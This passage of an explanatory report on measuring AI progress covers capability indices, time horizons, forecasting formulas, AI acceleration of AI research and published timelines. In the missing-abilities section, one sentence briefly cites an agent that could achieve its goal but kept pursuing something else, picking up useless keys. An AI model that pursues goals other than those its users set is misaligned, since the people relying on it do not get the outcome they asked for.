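| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

Raising the index from 145 to 150 adds 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI, while raising it from 169 to 174 adds half a percentage point. The index can keep rising after ARC-AGI saturates because harder benchmarks still separate the models.

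In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 an ECI of 174 and GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 169. Epoch AI calculates that the best ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 5-point gap is about 4.3 months of progress. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for models without built-in reasoning, the same gap would be 10 months. Stating the gap in months is useful because readers only need to know how quickly the best models have been gaining points, not what a point is worth.

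The 4.3-month figure is rough. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or about three points either way. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds new results and recalculates them all. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, three fewer than it had by November, and three points correspond to 2.6 months.

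Lee's scores also vary by field, which makes it harder to measure distance with a single number. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind it overall but three points ahead in software engineering.

### Where the index gets its intervals

Epoch AI calls the ECI scale linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the scale's zero is arbitrary, so a score of 174 does not mean that a model is 16% more capable than GPT-5, which scores 150. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Lewis notes that Epoch AI originally put GPT-5 at 2.7.

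Lewis argues that the intervals are also a product of the method. Benchmark scores are percentages, which the logistic curve converts into points. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, for instance, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one point and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves can fit the same results about as well and would space the models differently. The method also assumes that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

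Lewis concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture. The choice of benchmarks is more worrying, because designers aim their tests at the models of the day. The number of new benchmarks grew quickly in 2024, and most of the new ones tested mathematics, programming or multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the reasoning models then coming out. Lewis estimates that these separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks, so part of the increase from 6 points a year to 14 could come from the tests. Time horizons also began growing faster at about the same time, but METR's collection combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones that probably separate models more sharply, so the two measures may share a distortion. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

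The ECI also has no human score, which matters more for a comparison with people. Adding one would be hard, because some benchmarks are easy for people and hard for models. In a made-up example, two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, and a person scores 10% on one, a test of advanced mathematics, and 95% on the other, a test of reading pictures. By the formula, the person's ECI is 138 according to the first and 189 according to the second. An average of the two would describe neither ability, so the index is much better for measuring the distance between two models than between a model and a person.

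### Hours or doublings

Time horizons are measured in hours, which have a true zero and a plain meaning, but ability is probably not proportional to them. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had one of about 12. If ability were proportional to hours, it would have grown more between those two releases than it had from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

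The next table compares the same models on three scales, using METR's January estimates (February for Opus 4.6) and Epoch AI's scores. Each row gives the gain over the previous model.

| Step | Gain in hours | Gain in doublings of the horizon | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o3 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
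| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Share of the total gain made in the last step | 56% | 15% | 17% |

The last ten weeks of the three-year period since GPT-4 account for more than half of the progress when it is measured in hours, but about a sixth when it is measured in doublings or ECI points. The models and their test results are the same in each column.

This is why AI progress follows a steady line on a chart of the ECI but curves sharply upwards on a chart of METR's horizon in hours. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, so the horizon grows about sevenfold each year.

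Lewis thinks doublings are probably closer to what we mean by ability, because as a task gets harder for someone, the time it takes them tends to multiply rather than grow by a fixed amount. A question from a doctoral exam might take a mathematics student an hour and most other adults weeks with a textbook, if they managed it at all. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, an AI that improves steadily will have an exponentially growing horizon. Lewis also finds that each doubling comes with an increase of about 6 percentage points in the share of METR's tasks completed, or roughly 14 tasks out of 228.

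Time could still be the right unit for some purposes. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so an AI that can do jobs twice as long might be worth twice as much. But the link between time horizons and economic value looks weak so far. Lewis notes that while horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of programmers found that AI's effect on their productivity ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats about the gain.

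### Prediction loss

*Prediction loss* measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of a text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, so loss is another ratio scale. It falls in a very regular way as developers train larger models on more data.

Lewis compares loss to reaction time in people. Reaction time has exact units and is weakly related to intelligence, but someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as intelligent. Similarly, nobody knows how much a 1% lower loss would improve an agent's chance of making a shop break even.

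### What a change of scale can't alter

Some facts stay the same on every scale that keeps the models in the same order. If one model's horizon is longer than another's in hours, it is also longer in doublings. The month in which an AI first matched professional forecasters is the same whether the chart shows points, odds or percentages.

An estimator can safely report the order of the systems, the date when one of them crossed a threshold, and how it compared with people at that threshold. Statements like "twice as big an advance as last year's" or "progress is accelerating" may be true on one scale and false on another, so anyone making them needs to justify the choice of scale.

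Plotting a single measure differently doesn't change the order of the models, but switching to another measure can. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are level on the ECI, but Opus 4.5 has a longer time horizon by METR's central estimates (5.3 hours, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5).

### Distance as a fraction of the way

Another approach is to ask experts how far their field has come, without defining a scale. Starting around 2012, Robin Hanson informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10%, and most had noticed no acceleration. At a constant rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, leaving 180 to 380 after subtracting the 20 already gone.

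Hanson asked people about the subfield they knew and a period they had lived through, which they could judge better than the future of AI as a whole. But the sample was small, and the calculation needs two things the researchers could not supply.

The first is a known endpoint. The fraction completed is the distance covered divided by the total distance, which was unknown because nobody had reached the end. Suppose a researcher thinks the field has come 5% of the way, but the remaining problems are easier than they look, so the true total is half as long. The field has actually come 10% of the way, and the estimate drops from 400 years to 200.

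It also needs a steady pace. Suppose a field has come 10% of the way in 20 years, or half a percent a year. At that pace, the remaining 90% would take 180 years. If the pace starts to double every five years (a made-up rate), it would take about 23. The researchers reported no past acceleration, but that couldn't rule out a later change in method, money or computing power.

The fraction also depends on the scale. Suppose the endpoint is a 50% time horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours, and the best AI has a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. Measured in hours, AI has come 24% of the way. Measured in doublings since GPT-2, which had a two-second horizon in 2019, it has come about 16.1 of the 18.2 needed, or 89% of the way. Experts who answer "a quarter" and "nearly there" may therefore agree on the facts but use different scales.

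### Distance as a list of missing abilities

People who distrust all these numbers often list what AI still can't do and treat the length of the list as the distance. A typical list has six items:

- *hierarchical planning*, or breaking a task into smaller tasks that contain smaller ones still
- *continual learning*, or learning from experience after training has ended
- learning from video
- learning from a few examples, as people do
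- *generalization*, or coping with situations unlike those in the training data
- reliability.

Such a list is more informative than a single score because it shows what to work on and test. For example, a tester could check for continual learning by measuring whether a shop agent makes fewer ordering mistakes in its sixth month than in its first, and whether a new human manager improves more over the same period.

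Getting a distance from this list is much harder. If each of the six problems takes five years to solve, the whole list takes five years if researchers work on all of them at once, but 30 if each solution depends on the one before. Most of the problems are also matters of degree. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that if language models turned out to have disappointing economic value, the most likely reason would be reliability. But an agent that succeeds 99% of the time may be reliable enough to choose candles and far too unreliable to fly a plane, so no single success rate would show that reliability has been solved.

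An item may also turn out to be unnecessary. Current models stop learning when their training ends, which looks like a serious handicap for an agent that has to run a shop for a year, but keeping notes may make up for this. OpenAI's coding agent can now have GPT-6 Astra keep notes through a long job and search its earlier work for details the notes left out. It is unclear whether notes can replace learning over months. They may work for facts about suppliers but fail for a skill such as judging what customers will like.

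Similarly, the ability to learn from few examples matters more for some goals than others. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, started from 971,000 games played by people. At ten minutes a game, that is more than 18 years of continuous play, far more than a person needs to become good. AlphaStar still beat nearly everyone, because the games were available. A system that needs so many examples would fail at a goal for which few exist, such as negotiating a particular merger.

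The list may also be incomplete, so someone could solve all six problems and then discover another. For example, none of the six covers an agent that has the skill to achieve a goal but pursues something else, like the agent that kept picking up useless keys.

Lists also go out of date. One sceptic who used this list argued that language models had made no progress on any item. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence of progress on generalization, since the games were new to the model. The games are small and self-contained, though, so the model might not cope as well with an unfamiliar business. Anyone who still lists generalization as missing now has to specify which kind.

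### Forecasting a threshold without a true scale

Lewis's argument rules out many statements about the size of AI progress, but it is less of a problem for forecasts of when an AI will cross a particular threshold. For those, the forecaster needs a measure that has changed in a regular way over time and needs to know its value at the threshold. The units don't have to stand for equal amounts of ability. A cook can use a thermometer with unevenly spaced marks to predict when a pan of water will boil, if water always boils at the same mark and the cook knows how quickly the reading usually passes the marks before it.

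The choice of scale affects the forecast. Suppose the best time horizon is 10 hours in January and 20 in July, and the threshold is 80. A straight line on a scale of hours rises by 10 every six months and reaches 80 three years after July. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means the horizon doubles every six months, so it reaches 80 one year after July. Past data can be used to check which kind of line has predicted better, since neither is correct by definition.

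Epoch AI ran this kind of test in April 2026. After putting time horizons on a logarithmic scale, it fitted eight types of curve to the earlier part of its data and checked how well each predicted the results of the following months, then repeated this with one more data point each time. On three of its four measures, including the ECI and time horizons, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for models without built-in reasoning and a steeper one for reasoning models. Several curves that bend upwards did almost as well, so the test is stronger evidence against a single straight line than for any particular curve.

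For example, on the ECI, OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scores 136.6, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. A straight line through those two points reaches 160 around 10 April 2026. The first model above 160 was GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April. The test is generous because Epoch AI has refitted the scores since 2025, but the two-week error doesn't depend on whether a point always stands for the same amount of ability.

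The harder requirement is knowing which score marks the crossing. Nobody knows which ECI score, if any, corresponds to being able to do a researcher's job. The two models that lead the index failed to meet the employee standard in Hong's test of real work at Epoch AI, so a forecaster can infer only that a score of about 174 wasn't enough. The required score could be 180 or 250, or no score may be enough if the index leaves out something the job needs.

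A forecaster can avoid this problem by tracking a measure close to the goal. Lewis recommends replacing general questions about capability with specific ones, and considers economic figures the least bad summary, since people already care about wages and unemployment. For a goal-to-action mapper, the closest measure is its success rate on a fixed sample of people's goals, compared with that of the people who would otherwise do the work. The threshold is the point where the two rates meet. With several years of results, a forecaster could test which kind of curve predicts the gap between the rates.

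## Turning a measured distance into a date

Nobody has several years of results on a fixed sample of people's goals, so most forecasters extrapolate time horizons instead. If the best AI's horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go. METR's latest results suggest a present 50% horizon of roughly 40 hours. A target of 2,000 hours, or one person's working year, is 50 times that, which is 5.6 doublings. That takes about 20 months at one doubling every 3.6 months, the rate since METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues, and about 40 months at one every seven months, the rate in METR's original study. Counting from December 2026, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in August 2028 at the faster rate and April 2030 at the slower one.

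| Target horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours (two working weeks) | 1.0 | 4 | 7 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2.1 | 7 | 14 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 5.6 | 20 | 40 |
| 6,000 hours (three working years) | 7.2 | 26 | 51 |
| 200,000 hours (100 people for a year) | 12.3 | 44 | 86 |

The date is much less sensitive to the target than to the doubling time. Making the target 100 times longer adds only two years at the faster rate, while a doubling time twice as long doubles the whole wait. Errors in the present horizon also matter fairly little. If the true horizon is 17 hours instead of 40, the date moves later by 4 to 9 months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 7 to 18 months, since 80% horizons are four to six times shorter.

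### Adding a lag for real work

These dates apply to tasks like METR's, which have clear instructions and mostly involve software. In Naam's comparison, horizons on OpenAI's internal work were 33 times shorter than benchmarks imply. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which adds 18 months at the faster rate and 35 months at the slower one. The working-year target then moves to early 2030 at the faster rate, or early 2033 at the slower one.

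This correction is only an illustration. Naam's ratio compares 80% horizons, but the 40 hours is a 50% horizon, and the ratio between 50% horizons is more like 12 to 18. The tasks also differ, and some of the tasks OpenAI's researchers delegated may have been impossible.

The biggest unknown is how fast horizons grow on real work. Rough estimates from OpenAI's records put the internal 50% horizon at 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. At that rate it would reach 2,000 hours in a little over four years. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes, and at that rate it would take 25 years to reach 2,000 hours. Both results come from the same four success rates, so they are far too unreliable to use as forecasts.

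### How long a horizon is enough

The 2,000-hour target is a guess. In the March essay that discussed Claude Opus 4.6's results, Cotra questioned whether AI needs a horizon that long. Several people can't share the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide. A month's work often goes faster when people take separate pieces, and projects that take years nearly always consist of smaller milestones. Few year-long tasks are as hard to divide as an hour-long bug fix, although Cotra thinks a mathematician's year on one hard conjecture might be.

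If every long project divides like this, an AI that can consistently do tasks of some finite length, say 80 hours (one doubling from 40), could keep making progress on projects of any size. Some copies would manage and divide up the work, and others would do the pieces. All would keep records so that no single agent had to hold the whole project in memory.

"Consistently" is a demanding condition, though. A 2,000-hour project contains 25 pieces of 80 hours. If an AI succeeds at each piece 80% of the time, independently, it gets all 25 right only 0.4% of the time. At 99% per piece, it does so 78% of the time. Managers could order a second attempt at a failed piece, but on METR's tasks an AI that fails a task once usually fails it again.

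Cotra expects splitting probably won't fully work. People on a team benefit from understanding the whole project in ways a list of assignments doesn't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that workers don't need this understanding might take two months. The manager would then need a horizon of about 330 hours, three doublings from 40 instead of one. But agents are cheap and patient, so they could do far more planning and record-keeping than a human team would tolerate. Cotra thinks this might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

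Forecasters have changed the time horizon they require as models improved. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecast when an *Automated Coder* will arrive. They define it as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he requires for this from three years to one because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

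By August, the same group considered it unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, add that people strongly disagree about whether each doubling takes less time than the last. In a made-up example where the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours after 16 months and becomes infinite after 36. If every doubling took 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours after 20 months and never become infinite.

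### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress may slow because companies have funded it by devoting a growing share of their computing budgets to reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January results, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share became sizable. A company can easily multiply its reinforcement learning by ten when it takes up 1% of the budget, but can only double it within the same budget once it takes up half. By November 2026, the slowdown had not yet appeared, and horizons were still growing about tenfold a year.

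AI's help with AI research could instead make the date earlier. To find out how much difference this help makes, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the findings.

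Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's estimates. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. With all developers' models included, the figure was 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

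Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it disclosed that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part a forecaster most needs.

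The public scores also fit another account quite well. The LessWrong post "dprkay's Shortform" (2026) redraws METR's chart with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump from a larger model wouldn't recur every year, so it is less useful for predicting future progress than a lasting change in slope.

A doubling time measured in 2026 already includes whatever help AI gave researchers that year, so halving the 3.6-month doubling time because of METR's report would count that help twice. AI's help would bring the date earlier than the doubling time implies only if that help keeps growing.

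### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026) thinks it could grow extremely quickly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more.

Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, and researchers speed up only the methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. (Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for other causes of the acceleration.) Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In the simplest model, where the two matter equally,

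rate of discovery = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

Discovering methods two to three times as fast with the same computing power requires four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed rises over time. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten times the labour, as if each researcher did ten days of work every day.

Direct estimates of how much AI speeds people up vary widely. A METR trial with software developers found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls that method unreliable, because some developers declined to take part or left out work they expected AI to speed up. Kwa (2026) calculates that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff merged each day implies that researchers became more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. Anthropic staff surveyed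 in April reported an average speedup of four times for coding, and by November staff were informally reporting about twelve.

The surveys deserve the least trust. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier one, objected to its small sample and framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. The estimates cover different people, months and kinds of work, so they don't all contradict one another. But a forecaster could find some support for almost any number between 1 and 12.

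METR's tests of individual models suggest that people are still necessary for research. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Based on evidence available on 23 September, METR (2026) also thought that the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, although it was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks.

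AI can greatly speed up research long before automating all of it. If it makes 80% of a researcher's work 50 times faster and doesn't help with the rest (made-up figures), the researcher works 4.6 times as fast overall. Further gains on the 80% would hardly help, because the remaining 20% limits the overall speed-up to five times. If AI also takes over that last part, the limit disappears, which is why many forecasters treat full automation of research as the most important milestone.

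### What could limit the feedback

Better AI speeds up research, which leads to better AI, but this loop can still slow down. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each improvement makes research 20% faster. If the next improvement takes 30% more work, it takes about 8% longer than the last one, and progress slows. If it takes only 10% more work, it takes about 8% less time, and progress accelerates. Cotra notes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The timeline therefore depends heavily on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which no one outside the companies can measure well.

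The need for experiments also limits the pace of research. In the simple model above, 100 times the labour with the same computing power produces discoveries only 10 times as fast. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have dominated recent growth in model capabilities, but that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers also have to train a new model before most improvements take effect, and by outside estimates the largest training runs last three or four months.

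AI companies have continued to bring in money for computing. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the revenue growth of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized 8-fold in 2026. In February, however, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that they expected the growth of both training compute and companies' research staff to slow. Without more help from AI, that slowdown would lengthen the doubling time.

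Coding agents may do less to overcome limits on data than any other limit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public methods and public data collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the gain came from data. If that also holds for the largest models, an AI that only wrote better training code would speed up the smaller part of progress. But the models were tiny by current standards, and AI can also help to filter data or write more of it.

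### The recent fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's figures on *pretraining loss* may be an early sign of faster progress. Pretraining loss is a model's prediction error after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on samples of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a turning point in February 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

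The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at about the time of the turning point. On this account, the rapid fall is the company catching up, and it should end once the backlog is used up. This explanation fits the near-absence of progress in the years before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it.

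Even if loss really did start falling faster, horizon doubling times wouldn't necessarily shorten to match. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Horizons grew quickly in 2024 and 2025 while OpenAI's loss barely moved. If the gains from reinforcement learning run out, horizon growth could therefore slow even while loss keeps falling.

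### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has built these considerations into a computer model. It measures progress in *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A company that doubles its computing power and finds methods that need half as much for the same result has four times the effective compute.

The model first estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Forecasters can do this by extrapolating time horizons, AI companies' revenue or *coding uplift*, the number of times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The model then simulates AI speeding up the research that produces better methods, which raises effective compute further. How much AI speeds up this research depends partly on *research taste*, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments. Since August the model has also included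 the time needed to train a new AI with the improvements, which makes very fast progress less likely.

Lifland and colleagues give a simplified version that works much like the time-horizon formula. It extrapolates uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI is no help:

months to target = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The target is then log₂(19), or 4.2, doublings away, which takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. If the present uplift were only 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, reaching the target would take 44 months, until spring 2030. The simplified version doesn't require choosing a sufficient horizon, but it does require measuring present uplift, on which the evidence is poor.

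Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because of METR's report on Anthropic, which they read as implying that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They forecast when a *Superhuman AI Researcher* will arrive, which is roughly when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI.

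| Method | Forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's data on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

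The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. Most rely on data from Anthropic, so a peculiarity of that company or a mistake in METR's report could shift several of their results at once. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, the speed-up due to AI would be 1.24 times instead of 1.7, which would remove most of the reason for the new forecasts.

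The February date is the least secure. It is based only on model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, but in August even the group's most aggressive version of the model gave that less than a 4% chance. The forecast therefore relies on the model's outliers, and Lifland and colleagues have not settled why the model was wrong. The date moves later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

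In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a simpler model based on this one, with eight parameters. According to METR's *Notes*, it predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, much later than the original model's forecast. Kwa published before most of the year's results were in, so the gap between the two forecasts reflects new evidence as well as different assumptions.

### Counting jobs instead

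All these methods extrapolate from AI systems or the people who build them, but Robin Hanson prefers to extrapolate from the economy. He tracks how quickly machines replace human workers. Because the pace has been slow and fairly steady, he thinks AI that can do nearly everything people do could take about a century to arrive.

Liron Shapira instead tracks the breadth and depth of AI's optimization power, meaning how many fields AI is entering and how well it does in each. Language models add breadth because they answer questions on any subject. A driverless taxi that handles more unusual situations than last year's adds depth, even if few drivers have lost their jobs. By this measure, Shapira saw progress accelerating in 2024, while Hanson's measure showed little change.

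Job data cover much of what benchmarks leave out, because employers pay for the whole job, including unclear instructions, awkward customers and rare emergencies. AI companies also can't train a model to do well on job data. Jobs vary in difficulty, so if AI were getting close to replacing people in general, it should already be replacing many people in the easier jobs. Hanson can fairly ask why such an important trend has had so little effect on employment.

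The main objection is that the warning might come too late. If a job consists of 20 tasks and AI can do 19 of them, the employer still needs someone for the last one. Employment in that job may barely change until AI learns that task, especially if the cheaper work attracts more customers. Companies also take time to reorganize. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, job statistics that lag a year behind the technology reflect AI with a tenth of the current horizon. Shapira argues that the data for a sudden leap to superintelligence might arrive over a year, a month or even a day, so forecasters need to understand what would cause such a leap instead of waiting for the trend.

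The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend most on AI speeding up research, which national employment figures also wouldn't show. AI could double the pace of research at one company without replacing a noticeable number of workers anywhere. Hanson himself expects the next great economic change to be abrupt. In his main scenario, the world economy's doubling time falls from about 15 years to two months. He and Shapira therefore disagree mostly about whether present AI is the start of such a change, and a long record of job losses from earlier machines can't settle that.

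Other economic measures don't support a century either. Suppose AI companies have $100 billion in annual revenue and wages worldwide total $50 trillion a year. AI revenue would match wages in three years if it grew eightfold a year, and in a little over five at 2024's 3.2-fold rate. Such growth almost certainly can't last that long, and matching total wages isn't the same as replacing workers. Still, the example shows that Hanson's estimate of a century comes from his choice of trend, not from using economic data.

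### Current forecasts

People who publish dates are often forecasting different events. The AI Futures Project's estimates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, had expected superintelligence to be most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he explains that he recently shortened that estimate, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil gave longer estimates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published two weeks later.

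| Forecaster and date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median November 2027 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median January 2029 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
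| Patel, November 2026 | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Hanson, 2024 | AI that can do nearly everything people do | About a century |

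Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model, but their forecasts still differed by more than two years in August. Lifland was also far less certain, giving a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070. Erdil's two estimates are compatible, since someone can see a real chance of a very fast route and still expect a long wait if it doesn't happen.

The time-horizon formula shows what each forecast requires. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 40-hour horizon grows to about 490 hours, or three working months, by the end of 2027. A Superhuman AI Researcher could therefore arrive in 2027 only if a horizon of about that length is enough, perhaps because long projects can be split up, as Cotra suggests, or if AI's help with research makes the doublings come faster. By the end of 2028 the horizon would be about two and a half working years, so Patel's forecast for AI researchers requires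 only that the present pace continue.

Full automation by 2040 fits a much slower trend. The working-year target and Naam's factor of 33 leave 10.7 doublings, which over 13 years means one every 15 months, about half the average speed since 2019. A 2040 date would also fit if the present pace continued in software but physical work, or work that needs judgment, took many more years.

A century would mean that time horizons double about every nine years. Every measured trend is much faster, so anyone who accepts Hanson's estimate has to reject time horizons as a guide to replacing people, not just expect them to grow more slowly.

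## Checking estimates against past forecasts

Nobody can check yet whether full automation will arrive in 2040, but many older AI forecasts were about dates that have now passed. Comparing them with what happened shows how far off forecasters usually are, and in which direction.

### How to score a forecast

Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that an AI agent will run a shop at a profit for six months in a row by the end of 2027. This forecast has an event, a date and a probability, but it still needs a *resolution rule*, which settles doubtful cases in advance. For example, the rule should specify whose accounts determine whether the shop made a profit, and whether the shop counts if a person chose the stock.

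The Brier score for this forecast would be 0.49 if the event happened (0.7²) and 0.09 if it didn't (0.3²). Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. A tester can learn very little from one result, since events given a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. Checking that they do takes many forecasts. Similarly, ranges from the 20th to the 80th percentile should contain the true value 60% of the time.

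Even a long record of predictions is hard to interpret if they didn't include probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would be excellent if the predicted events had seemed unlikely, but poor if everyone had expected them.

It also helps to compare a forecast with a simple trend line. If the forecast is no more accurate than the trend line, the forecaster's judgment didn't improve the prediction.

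### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, including one for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by 31 December. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of just under five hours.

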